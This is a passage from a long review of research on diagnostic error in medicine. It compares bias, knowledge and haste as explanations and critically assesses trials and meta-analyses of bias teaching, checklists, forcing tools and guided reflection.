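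The experiment gives firmer support to a simpler claim, that two hours of practice on a group of diseases improves the diagnosis of new cases of those diseases a week later. The knowledge explanation predicts this improvement, and the result is encouraging because the residents got no prompt or checklist during the test. The experiment doesn't rule out bias, since a single misleading case appears to have lowered scores from 0.36 to 0.24 among residents who hadn't practised on the relevant diseases. Even the residents who had practised got most of the cases wrong.

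### What residents looked at

If bias makes doctors overlook evidence, tracking their eyes should show it. In a 2024 experiment, Staal and colleagues fitted 19 residents with eye-trackers and gave each of them 12 written cases, each with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. Half of the suggestions were wrong. In one case, a 32-year-old woman undergoing IVF had pain that had moved to the lower right of her abdomen. The correct diagnosis was a twisted ovary, and the misleading suggestion was appendicitis.

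Residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when given a correct suggestion and 20% when given a wrong one. Each resident saw both kinds, so knowledge can't explain the gap. Every case came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions doing harm rather than correct ones helping.

The eye movements fit less well with the idea that bias makes doctors overlook evidence. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion, or replaced it with another wrong diagnosis, spent 3.9 seconds looking at the findings that pointed to the right answer. Residents who had received the correct suggestion spent about the same, whether or not they got the case right. So the residents who went wrong had looked at the evidence but hadn't used it. Residents looked longer only in the 22 instances where they overcame a wrong suggestion, spending 6.3 seconds on the relevant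 findings and looking back at them more often. They also spent 86 seconds on the whole case, compared with 71 for those who failed to overcome one.

In this study, the slower answers were better. Staal and her co-authors can't tell whether looking longer led residents to the right diagnosis or whether residents who already knew the disease knew where to look. They lean towards knowledge, because studies of medical images show that experts spend more time than novices on the parts that matter. With 19 residents and 22 successes, either explanation is still possible. Residents were also about equally confident in all conditions, between 64% and 67%, which is worrying because their confidence didn't show when a suggestion had misled them.

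### Whether thinking comes in two kinds

Much of the dispute about haste rests on a version of dual-process theory that its leading proponents reject. In 2013 Evans and Stanovich called it a persistent fallacy to blame Type 1 processing for all bad thinking and to expect Type 2 processing always to produce correct answers. On this view the theory never implied that slowing down would improve diagnosis, so the Canadian results don't refute it. But if fast and slow thinking can each be right or wrong, the theory doesn't explain misdiagnosis until someone specifies when each kind fails.

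The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh go further in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), arguing that there aren't two kinds of thinking. The usual division treats one kind as unconscious, unintended, effortless and uncontrollable, and the other as the reverse. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that many mental processes mix them. For example, a cardiologist reading an electrocardiogram recognises the pattern with little effort, but she does it on purpose and can stop. Rotgans (2015), in *It is time to progress beyond the System 1 versus System 2*, also urged medical educators to move past the dichotomy.

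Evans and Stanovich can answer part of this, because they don't define the two types of thinking by speed or effort. That doesn't help much with medical research, where investigators typically measure speed and infer the type of thinking from it. Staal and colleagues accept that the two types blend in practice. Lambe concluded in her thesis that the model was reasonably useful for analysing error, but that nobody had rigorously tested its application to diagnosis.

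The psychologist Wim De Neys accepts the distinction between intuition and deliberation but questions what answers intuition can produce. In some of his experiments, people first answer a reasoning puzzle under a strict time limit while holding something else in memory, which leaves little room for deliberation. They then answer again without a time limit. Most people who end up with the right answer had already given it the first time. People who choose the tempting wrong answer are often less confident than they are on a similar puzzle without one. De Neys infers that people have several intuitions at once, some of them logically sound, and that the strongest tends to determine their answer.

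If diagnosis works like this, the doctor may have felt a slight doubt about the calf before he settled on heart failure, and training could teach him to take such doubts seriously. The evidence that doctors feel these doubts is mixed, since residents in the 2021 experiment were less confident when they were wrong, but those in the eye-tracking experiment were not. The puzzles also depend on rules of arithmetic or logic that nearly everyone has practised since school, whereas a doctor who never learned what one swollen leg suggests would have no sound intuition to notice.

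### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would establish what each doctor knows before testing how they use it. Researchers could first ask doctors what causes breathlessness and how to tell the causes apart. Some weeks later, they would give the same doctors written cases, randomly choosing which cases include a misleading note and which have a strict time limit. Missing knowledge couldn't explain errors by doctors who had shown they knew the disease. Bias would be the better explanation if those errors occurred mainly with the misleading note, and haste if they occurred mainly under the time limit. Because the early questions might remind doctors of the diseases in the cases, some doctors should answer them only afterwards.

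Even this design wouldn't settle the argument with the McMaster group, who count knowledge that doctors fail to retrieve as missing knowledge. Only a comparison of remedies could do that. Researchers could give some residents two hours of practice on look-alike diseases and others two hours on recognising risky situations, then test both groups on the practised diseases and on others. Croskerry's view implies that training in risky situations should help with both sets, while the McMaster view implies that only diagnosis of the practised diseases should improve.

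Reviews of real errors could be more informative if reviewers judged a mixture of correct and incorrect diagnoses without knowing the outcomes. They would have to judge the notes as they stood when the diagnosis was made, before any later scan or autopsy.

Hospitals could also test how naming a diagnosis in the triage note affects doctors. Ly and his co-authors suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms without a diagnosis. For breathless patients with heart failure, a department could choose at random whether the doctor's screen shows that diagnosis beside the symptoms. If the differences in the veterans' data are real, about 700 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of showing that doctors test less for embolism when they see the diagnosis. Showing that they also find fewer embolisms in the department would take about 11,000 in each group.

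## Trials of bias teaching, checklists and forcing tools

Besides guided reflection, researchers have tested three kinds of remedy for errors in diagnostic thinking. Bias teaching covers common errors in advance and leaves clinicians to apply the lesson. Checklists present clinicians with questions or candidate diagnoses while they work on a case. Forcing tools make them do something, such as name the worst possibility, before they settle on an answer. These kinds overlap, since many forcing tools are checklists. The trials suggest that a tool's content matters a great deal.

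### Teaching clinicians about bias

Bias teaching is meant to help doctors monitor their own thinking, so that a doctor who understands availability bias notices when a case might trigger it and deliberately looks further. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this on final-year medical students at McMaster during a four-week emergency medicine rotation. In a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's work, 145 students learned about availability bias and search satisficing (stopping the search once one diagnosis turns up). They practised watching for both biases on realistic cases and got feedback. Another 46 students were given 90 minutes for private study instead.

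More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam that included six test cases. Two cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger joint. Two had only one, to check whether the seminar made students look for problems that weren't there. The last two looked like a common disease but were a rarer one, such as a lung abscess resembling pneumonia.

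| Cases | What the students did | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagnoses | Searched for the second | 52% | 48% |
| One diagnosis | Named a second that didn't exist | 64% | 77% |
| Uncommon disease | Identified it | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups named a non-existent second diagnosis more often than they searched for a real one. They were evidently willing to keep looking but couldn't tell when there was a second diagnosis to find, which a seminar on bias doesn't teach.

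Sherbino and his co-authors didn't assign students at random. The first eight groups through the department got the seminar and the next three didn't, and a curriculum change then ended recruitment early. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points but could easily have missed one of five or ten. The untaught students got the main diagnosis right less often in the single-diagnosis cases (55% against 76.5%), so they may have been weaker to begin with, which would have made the seminar look better than it was.

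Sherbino and colleagues suggest that the seminar may not help students because novices reason slowly and have little fast thinking to correct. Experienced doctors might gain more, since in an experiment the paper cites, they were more likely than novices to settle on a wrong diagnosis when its features came early in the case. But Croskerry had specifically proposed training novices, so the trial was a fair test of that proposal.

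Other studies of bias teaching have had better results, mostly because they measured something other than diagnosis. Lambe describes several in her thesis. Reilly and colleagues (2013) gave 38 residents a year-long course of lectures, group discussions, online modules and videos. They then did better than 42 others on the researchers' own 13-question test about biases and how to counter them. Schnapp and Shah (2014) gave residents a half-hour lecture on ten kinds of diagnostic error. Three months later, the 37 who completed the study had improved at identifying only three of the ten in written cases. Two older studies found that seminars raised students' scores on questionnaires about bias or styles of thinking.

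A doctor could get full marks on any of these tests and still send the woman with the swollen calf to the ward with a diuretic, because knowing about biases is only the first step in debiasing. Error-spotting tests also rely on someone to decide which error each case contains, and when Zwaan and her co-authors asked experts to do this, the experts hardly agreed.

Few researchers have checked whether bias teaching improves diagnosis. Nendaz and colleagues (2011) added self-reflection and some cognitive psychology to the usual case seminars for sixth-year students. According to Lambe, the 15 students who attended these seminars produced better lists of possible diagnoses than 14 others, but their final diagnoses were no more accurate. In their review of the causes of error, Norman and colleagues called teaching people to recognise biases ineffective at reducing errors.

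That verdict is probably too sweeping, because at least one randomised trial from another profession found a benefit. Hartigan and colleagues describe Jenkins's trial of mental health professionals, who diagnosed written cases that might or might not be bipolar disorder in a child. Those who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes than those who hadn't. The participants were working professionals, not students, which fits Sherbino's suggestion that experience matters. The training also concerned a single disorder, so participants may have learned which mistakes clinicians make with that disorder rather than a general skill. Such training would be closer to the McMaster group's teaching with cases than to a lecture on anchoring.

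### Lists of diagnoses and reminders about bias

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes two kinds of diagnostic checklist. Content checklists provide medical knowledge or help clinicians recall it, for example by listing the possible causes of a symptom or the steps for reading a test. Process checklists are meant to make clinicians think more deliberately. Many are debiasing checklists, which prompt doctors to consider whether they might be anchoring or have looked only for evidence that supports their diagnosis. AHRQ reports that content checklists have reduced errors in several studies, though often only slightly or only for some clinicians.

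Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of checklist. According to Lambe's summary, 182 senior medical students diagnosed five written cases by intuition and then reviewed them with a checklist. The 91 who used a list of possible diagnoses became more accurate, but the 91 who used a debiasing checklist didn't. Both groups reviewed the cases, so a second look alone can't explain the difference. The gain from the list of diagnoses was very small, however, and it appeared on the easy cases in one group and on the difficult cases in another, according to Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*.

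The cardiologist Matthew Sibbald had earlier found a much clearer benefit from a content checklist for electrocardiograms. The checklist prompted doctors to calculate the heart rate, confirm the rhythm along the whole strip, consider whether each chamber was enlarged, look for signs of poor blood supply and check the timing of each part of the beat. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013), 15 cardiology fellows read 12 difficult electrocardiograms in their usual way, then checked six of their readings without the checklist and the other six with it.

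Without the checklist, the fellows corrected about 2% of their errors, improving eight readings and making seven worse. With it, they corrected 19%, improving 19 readings and making four worse, and spent 63 seconds on each reading instead of 35. Sibbald and his co-authors think the benefit came from more than the extra time, since checking without a list had achieved almost nothing. But nobody spent 63 seconds checking without the list, so time may explain part of the gain. The fellows also always did the unaided check first.

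In a later study of clinicians with varying experience, Sibbald found that novices benefited most from such a checklist. The benefit didn't depend on whether clinicians said they had reasoned quickly or analytically. If the checklist worked mainly by moving people from fast thinking to slow, those who reported fast thinking should have gained more. A checklist for examining the heart had a smaller effect. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among the 191 residents in the simulator experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, according to AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of published trials. Only residents who could examine the simulator again benefited.

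In the most demanding comparison of the two kinds of checklist, neither helped. In 2019, Sibbald and colleagues had 40 first-year residents and 21 residents or cardiology fellows with several more years of training read 20 electrocardiograms and then check each reading. One group checked with the 2013 content checklist, another with a debiasing checklist, and a third with only a general instruction to review their work. The researchers designed half the recordings to provoke a bias, either by including two abnormalities or by attaching a misleading suggestion such as "rule out atrial fibrillation".

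The groups made about the same number of errors. Participants changed only 97 of 1,220 readings, and those 97 averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after it. The debiasing checklist didn't help even with the recordings designed to provoke a bias, although the people using it had just studied the relevant biases and practised on similar examples. Doctors on a ward would rarely get such favourable conditions, so this is strong evidence against that checklist.

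The failure of the content checklist is harder to interpret. The 2013 recordings were more difficult. Fellows in that study made 1.58 errors per recording on their first reading, while the experienced group in 2019 made 0.60 and so had much less to correct. First-year residents made slightly fewer errors with either checklist, but chance could explain the difference. With 61 people split into three groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

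### When the right diagnosis is on the list

A list of diagnoses can help only with the diseases on it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the list omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. A short video introduced each patient, and the student then chose from 30 tests, including an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and recorded heart sounds.

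The researchers randomly assigned 90 students to three groups. Thirty worked as they normally would, 31 got a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them, and 29 got the same prompt and a list of 17 causes of breathlessness. For each student in the last group, the list included the correct diagnosis in only three of the six cases, and the researchers warned these students that it might be missing.

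| Condition | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Final diagnosis correct | Average confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

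The prompt alone hardly changed accuracy, but a list that included the right diagnosis raised it by 26 percentage points. Students who had to think of alternatives by themselves gained little, which is good evidence that the list helped by supplying the name of the disease. This explanation also fits the McMaster view of diagnostic error.

The list helped students think of the right diagnosis much more than it helped them choose it once they had. Students with only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%. When the right diagnosis was on the list, the figures were 89% and 75%. In both conditions, students rejected the right diagnosis in roughly one case in seven after writing it down. Lambe's students did the same after guided reflection.

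A list that lacked the right diagnosis lowered accuracy from 49% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, a list would need to include the right diagnosis in only about one case in five to improve on having no list, and in about one in three to improve on the prompt. A sensible list of causes of breathlessness would include it far more often. More troubling, students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were more confident than students with no list, although they were right no more often. A doctor who has gone through 17 causes may feel that he has been thorough and stop looking for others.

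A list of causes of breathlessness would probably have helped the woman with the swollen calf. Any reasonable list would include pulmonary embolism, and reading the words might have been enough to make the doctor examine her leg. With a debiasing checklist, he would have had to consider whether he was anchoring, and he would probably have decided he wasn't, since people rarely notice their own biases.

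Kämmer's students, though, spent 53 to 81 seconds longer on each case when they had a checklist. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (2017) reports that a checklist had some benefit, but that the time and effort of using it seem to have offset it.

### Checklists with real patients

The review *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* reports that most studies of doctors' thinking have taken place in experimental or simulated settings. Two trials tested checklists with real patients, but both were very small.

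In a 2014 study that Lambe describes, Graber and colleagues asked 15 senior emergency physicians to use general and symptom-specific checklists during their shifts. The physicians tended to consider more diagnoses and to order more tests and consultations than before, but the changes weren't statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure whether the diagnoses were right. If the trends are real, they could mean that physicians caught diseases they would have missed, or that patients had tests they didn't need.

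Ely and Graber (2015) measured diagnostic errors among 14 physicians, randomly assigned either to work as usual or to read out a list of possible causes of the patient's symptom after taking the history and examining the patient. The physicians saw 100 patients in all. A month later, the researchers checked the diagnoses against what had happened to the patients since. Error rates averaged 11% with the list and 18% without it. AHRQ lists the trial as showing no significant difference, and with so few physicians the gap could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to show whether the list prevents errors, though a real reduction of that size, about four errors in every ten, would be worthwhile. Reading the list took an average of 80 seconds, and only one physician corrected a wrong diagnosis because of it.

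### Tools that make the doctor stop

Forcing tools are meant to interrupt a first impression by giving a doctor a task to complete, not just a warning to bear in mind. Arzy and colleagues (2009) tested both on 51 senior doctors, in an experiment that Lambe also summarises. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, named the single detail that had most influenced them, and then diagnosed each case again as if that detail were absent. Two of the three groups had cases with a misleading detail, and one of those groups got a warning about it beforehand. The third group's cases contained a trivial detail instead.

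The warning made no difference to accuracy, but setting the influential detail aside significantly reduced errors. The doctor in the invented case would probably name "known heart failure" as that detail. Without it, he has a 74-year-old with shortness of breath and one swollen, sore calf, and a clot becomes the obvious diagnosis to consider.

The exercise is riskier with real patients than in the experiment, where the researchers had planted the details to mislead. A history of heart failure is real evidence, since heart failure is probably the cause in most breathless patients with that history. If doctors always discarded their strongest clue, they would reject many correct diagnoses. The exercise is safer for finding a second diagnosis to check than for choosing the final one.

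Asking doctors to argue for alternative diagnoses has a weaker record. In a 1994 experiment by Regehr and colleagues, 32 first-year residents diagnosed slides of common skin diseases no more accurately when they had to argue for other diagnoses than when they gave their first impression. However, Hartigan and colleagues report that a mnemonic checklist meant to make students examine their own thinking improved their decisions in written cases.

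Eoin O'Sullivan and Susie Schofield combined several of these ideas in a tool called SLOW, which they tested in the randomised trial reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. S stands for "Sure?", a question meant to counter overconfidence, L for "look", "lacking" and "link", O for considering the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario. The name is also an instruction to slow down. O'Sullivan and Schofield cite several studies in support of that advice, including the Canadian comparison by Norman and his colleagues, but that comparison found no benefit from slowing down.

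Medical students and doctors in Britain, Ireland and North America worked through ten online cases, each designed to provoke a particular bias. Those in the SLOW group had to complete a set of prompts after each case before moving on. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the tool to 0.45 more, so the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of even half a case. The SLOW group took about 25 minutes and the other group about 23, a difference that could be chance, so the tool may not have slowed participants down.

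O'Sullivan and Schofield recruited 300 people for the trial, largely through social media, but could analyse only about 76 of them (their published counts don't quite add up). They had planned for 168. Most of the others quit after a question or two. Those who stayed were presumably more patient than the average doctor, and O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some of them just clicked through the prompts. Some cases also depended on knowledge that no prompt could supply. Only one participant solved the base-rate case, which tested whether people consider how common a disease is.

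O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 other students and doctors, who talked through their thinking as they worked on the cases. The fifteen who used SLOW liked it and felt that it made them more careful, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought their reasoning improved. The interviewees seldom changed their answers, but some who kept a wrong diagnosis made safer plans. A score that counts only correct diagnoses misses this kind of benefit. If the doctor with the breathless woman had written "heart failure" but ordered a scan just in case, he would have scored zero and might have saved her life. However, O'Sullivan knew some of the interviewees and judged their reasoning with Schofield. Both acknowledge the irony that confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial.

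In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) tested a forcing tool on the wards of a hospital in Illinois. They gave senior residents a pocket card for rethinking a case step by step when a patient still had no clear diagnosis 24 hours after admission. The residents worked as usual for three months and were supposed to use the card for the next three. The residents identified 25 suitable patients in the first period but only seven in the second.

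Six of those seven patients (86%) got a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 25 (52%) in the first period. After adjustment for age and sex, the figures were 59% and 53%, and with so few patients that difference is no evidence of an effect. The study also counted changes of diagnosis without establishing whether the new diagnoses were correct. Some changes only refined the original diagnosis, such as from "pneumonia" to "aspiration pneumonia", the kind caused by inhaling food or fluid.

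The study is more informative about why doctors don't use such tools. Using the card took an average of 21 minutes per patient. When Walayat and colleagues asked the residents why they hadn't used it more, many said they had thought of it but hadn't had time, some had forgotten, and others thought none of their patients qualified. The woman with the swollen calf wouldn't have qualified, because her doctor was sure of his diagnosis.

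## What the systematic reviews found

Most trials of checklists and forcing tools were too small to be conclusive on their own, so researchers have combined them in systematic reviews. Reviewers search the literature by rules they fix beforehand, judge the quality of each qualifying study and, if the studies are similar enough, pool the results in a meta-analysis. The reviews suggest that reflection and similar tools slightly improve the diagnosis of written cases, but they offer far less evidence that patients benefit.

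### Twenty-eight trials in six groups

Mark Graber and his colleagues published an early review of cognitive interventions in 2012. Lambe reports that they found much enthusiasm but few experiments, most of them with trainees, and that they discussed whether anyone can improve intuition, since it works unconsciously and almost instantly. Saposnik and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same review, say that 41 studies supported three strategies: adding to doctors' knowledge and experience, improving their reasoning, and getting help from colleagues, experts or tools. These strategies cover almost every proposed intervention, so the review gave hospitals little help in choosing.

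Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed whether interventions aimed at fast or slow thinking help medical students and doctors diagnose better. They searched five databases for studies since 1990, hand-searched two journals and asked 13 researchers for unpublished work (five replied). They kept 28 studies from nearly 17,000 records, excluding interventions that only taught more medicine or brought in help from colleagues or software. The review therefore can't show whether reflection works better than teaching with cases, the remedy the McMaster group prefers.

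Lambe's thesis contains a longer version of the review. Adding up the samples that Lambe lists there gives the participant numbers below.

| Kind of intervention | Studies | Participants | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching about bias and reasoning | 6 | 753 | Gains on three questionnaires, little effect on cases |
| Checklists | 4 | 403 | Mixed |
| Cognitive forcing strategies | 3 | 114 | Mixed |
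| Guided reflection | 5 | 345 | Some effect in all five |
| Instructions to reason in a certain way | 7 | 865 | No significant difference in five |
| Others | 3 | 241 | Mixed |

The reviewers suspected that instructions on how to reason do little more than tell doctors to "think harder". They called guided reflection the most consistently successful approach, but "some effect" is an easy standard to meet, because an experiment with several subgroups has several chances to show one. In the 2008 experiment reflection helped only with complex cases, and in one from 2012 it helped residents but not students.

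Guided reflection's five successes in five studies also depend on how the reviewers sorted the trials. Ilgen's team ran two trials of a procedure in which doctors list alternative diagnoses and weigh the findings. Lambe notes that this closely resembles guided reflection, but the reviewers put both trials in a different category, instructions to reason in a certain way. One trial found a benefit. The other found none, and its 393 participants outnumbered those in all five guided reflection studies combined. If the reviewers had counted both as guided reflection, the approach would have succeeded in six of seven studies and failed in the largest.

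Mamede and Schmidt could defend how their review sorted the studies, because Ilgen's participants reflected before they had a diagnosis to check. Comparing sample sizes is also a little harsh, since four of the five guided reflection studies used within-subject designs, which need fewer people. Even so, the evidence for reflection was less uniform than the review made it look.

### Three pooled estimates

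In 2016, the reviewers didn't pool their results, because they thought each group contained too few studies and the field was too young for a combined figure to be useful. In the thesis, Lambe pooled at most five guided reflection trials and got a Hedges' g of 0.365 (95% interval 0.175 to 0.554), which Lambe describes as a small effect.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) searched more broadly, for studies published between 2000 and 2016 of any cognitive intervention meant to improve medical professionals' diagnoses. They screened 10,114 citations and kept 44 studies with 4,380 participants, covering reasoning courses, debiasing workshops, checklists, feedback, reflection and instructions to think analytically. They could pool results only for reflection, because of weaknesses in the other studies' methods. The pooled effect size was 0.38, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.52.

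Prakash and colleagues recommended three approaches as promising: practising reflection on a diagnosis already made, studying worked examples of reflection on contrasting cases, and immediate feedback. They considered the effectiveness of all other approaches unknown. Worked examples and feedback are ways of learning medicine from cases, much like the teaching the McMaster group favours.

Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, estimated the effect of tools that clinicians could use while they work, which earlier estimates had mixed with educational tools. They searched the literature up to October 2021, found 4,546 articles, and pooled 29 controlled experiments on diagnostic accuracy. The results varied widely, with an I² of 70%. When they excluded three experiments that had trained participants with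 the tool before measuring its effect, I² fell to 38%, and the remaining 26 gave a g of 0.20, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.29.

Programs that suggest diagnoses when a doctor enters a patient's findings offer a useful comparison. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* pools five studies that measured doctors' accuracy before and after using such a program. The last column of the table converts each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen person using the tool outscores a randomly chosen person without it, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

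| Analysis | What it pools | Effect size | 95% interval | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambe's thesis | Guided reflection | 0.365 | 0.175 to 0.554 | 60% |
| Prakash and colleagues | Reflection | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.52 | 61% |
| Staal and colleagues | Reasoning tools for the workplace | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 56% |
| *DDX Generators* | Diagnosis software, before and after | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 54% |

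If someone picked one clinician with a workplace tool and one without at random, the clinician with the tool would score higher about 56 times in 100, with an interval of 53 to 58. If the tools had no effect, the figure would be 50. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 means four more correct diagnoses in every 100 cases.

Staal and colleagues call their effect small but clinically important, while the review of diagnosis software describes the clinical significance of its effect as uncertain. The two effects are close in size and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a small gain on test cases matters.

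### Why reflection seems to do better than other tools

The estimates of 0.365 and 0.38 are probably not independent. The five guided reflection studies in Lambe's review appeared between 2008 and 2014, all within the period that Prakash and colleagues searched. If both analyses used mostly the same experiments, their estimates would agree even if those experiments shared a flaw.

Staal's estimate is lower partly because it covers more kinds of tool, including several checklists and forcing tools that had no measurable effect. But Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups, so their analysis doesn't show that reflection works better than other tools. It could still work better, because a subgroup comparison with 26 experiments could miss a moderate difference. The intervals of all three analyses overlap between 0.23 and 0.29, so all three could be estimating the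 same modest effect.

Counting one more trial as reflection could bring Lambe's estimate down to Staal's. If the larger of Ilgen's trials found a difference of exactly zero, averaging it with Lambe's 0.365, weighting each by its precision, would give about 0.19. This rough calculation leaves out the earlier trial by Ilgen's team, which favoured reflection and would raise the figure.

Test length also affects a trial's effect size. If doctors were all equally good and got 60% of cases right in the long run, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 24 points on a four-case test and about 11 on a 20-case test. A tool that added four points to everyone's accuracy would then have an effect size of 0.16 on the short test and 0.37 on the long one. Real doctors differ in ability, which makes the contrast less extreme. But trials of diagnosis have used anywhere from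 one case per person to 20 or more, so some of the variation between their effect sizes may come from test length.

When Staal and colleagues removed three experiments, I² fell from 70% to 38%. By the usual formula, an I² of 70% across 29 experiments implies a total variation, Q, of about 93, when chance alone would produce about 28. With the remaining 26 experiments, Q is about 40, when chance would produce about 25. The three experiments therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation beyond chance. The reason for removing them is sensible, since people who train with a tool may learn medicine from it as well as use it. But analysts who look for the source of variation can often find a group of studies that seems to explain it, so the more uniform result deserves a little less confidence than an I² of 38% would suggest.

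Staal later argued in a doctoral thesis, summarised in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence J. (Justine) Staal* (2023), that tools work by improving the knowledge clinicians can draw on, either in their own heads or through systems such as the electronic health record. Laura Zwaan, who was also an author of the 2022 meta-analysis, lists general debiasing and general checklists that tell doctors to slow down or reconsider as having little or no effect in a set of lecture slides, *Diagnostic reasoning and diagnostic error*.

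This agrees with the trials in which a list of diagnoses helped and a list of biases didn't. It rests on individual experiments rather than on the meta-analysis, which identified no feature that made a tool work better. There are also exceptions, such as the electrocardiogram experiment in which neither kind of checklist helped.

### Mistakes in the reviews

Reviewers copy numbers by hand and make mistakes. Lambe and colleagues report 2,732 participants, and the thesis repeats the figure, but the samples listed in the thesis add up to 2,721. The total may also count some people twice. In two experiments by Mamede's team, from 2010 and 2012, 84 students and residents diagnosed 12 written cases under the same three conditions, so the two articles may well describe a single experiment. If they do, the review covers about 2,640 different people. The reviewers counted the 2012 article as guided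 reflection and put the 2010 article among the others.

Lambe's review and Staal's both report 2,732 participants, Lambe's from 28 studies and Staal's from 29 experiments. These can't all be the same people. Four of Lambe's studies, with 533 participants, tested what people knew about bias, how they described their thinking or whether they could spot errors, and none measured diagnostic accuracy, which Staal's team required. The matching totals could be a coincidence or a copying error. An error wouldn't change the pooled effects, because analysts calculate those from each study's own results and sample size.

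Another error makes forcing strategies look better than they are. In the 2016 abstract, the reviewers wrote that these strategies improved accuracy and confidence judgements. In the article, they wrote that diagnoses improved in both experiments that asked doctors to consider alternatives. In her thesis, Lambe says that only one of the two found an improvement, because Regehr's residents did no better when they argued for other diagnoses.

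Even the remaining experiment, by Feyzi-Behnagh and colleagues, gives doubtful support. According to the thesis, both groups, 31 residents in all, diagnosed better by the end, and the group with extra help did better than the other only at judging how far to trust its answers. That leaves Arzy's experiment, in which doctors set aside a misleading detail that the researchers had planted, as the main evidence in the review that a forcing strategy improves diagnosis.

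Saposnik and colleagues made a bigger mistake when they reported the 2010 experiment on availability bias. They wrote that reflection improved accuracy with an odds ratio of 2.03 among second-year residents and 2.31 among first-year residents, which would mean that it more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. But 2.03 and 2.31 are the residents' average scores, out of 4, after they had reflected. The mistake is evident from the intervals printed beside them, which extend equally far above and below each figure. That is normal for an average but not for an odds ratio.

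If the scores are treated as proportions of correct answers, the real odds ratios are about 1.6 for the second-year residents and 1.3 for the first-year residents. Reflection therefore helped the first-year residents less, although the published figures imply that it helped them more.

### How good the trials are

Lambe and colleagues rated each study with a standard tool from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The tool's questions about randomisation applied to 15 of the 28 studies. According to the ratings in the thesis, only three of those clearly used a proper random method, four clearly didn't, and the reports of the other eight were too vague to tell. None of the 15 showed that researchers had kept the next assignment secret from the people enrolling participants, who might otherwise steer the stronger residents into one group.

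Reports were just as vague about scoring. The reviewers could be confident in only five of the 28 studies that the markers didn't know which method the participants had used. This matters when markers give half a point for a partly correct diagnosis, because a marker who hopes that reflection works may be more generous to participants who reflected.

The guided reflection studies were rated better than most in this assessment, partly because of gaps in the tool. Four of the five used a within-subject design, so the questions about randomly assigning people to groups didn't apply to them. The tool also has no question about whether the comparison was fair. Two of the experiments had no group that took a second look without reflecting, but a study with that flaw can still be rated low risk on every question that applies to it.

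The 2016 reviewers saw this problem and called for research to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of spending longer on a case. *Think Twice* later made that comparison and found no significant advantage for listing findings over rereading the case.

The reviewers also warned that overlapping teams had run four of the five guided reflection studies, with two researchers taking part in all four. Mamede, who led three of the four, is also an author of the 2022 meta-analysis. The fifth study, Myung's trial in Korea, found a benefit, but Lambe's own experiment with 186 students, which came too late for the review, did not. The overlap doesn't mean the results are wrong, but combining studies that share cases and scoring rules can make an accidental advantage look more certain.

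This research included few experienced doctors. Three of the 28 studies recruited only practising doctors, with 81 participants in total, including 15 cardiology fellows still training as specialists. The review therefore can't show whether reflection does more for senior doctors, who have more knowledge to draw on but make fewer mistakes to correct.

The reviewers were too relaxed about publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. They argued that it was unlikely to be a problem because some published studies had not reached statistical significance, but other failures could still be missing, and the reviewers ran no formal test. For guided reflection, where every included study was at least partly positive, a couple of unpublished failures could noticeably lower the pooled effect.

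A positive pooled effect wouldn't establish the dual-process explanation of error. Lambe found that nearly all the interventions tried to make people think more slowly, and none tried to improve fast thinking. Few of the researchers said exactly which mental process they were trying to change. A procedure designed to make doctors override a hunch might help for another reason, for example because writing down the findings makes them reread the case.

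### Recommendations that outran the evidence

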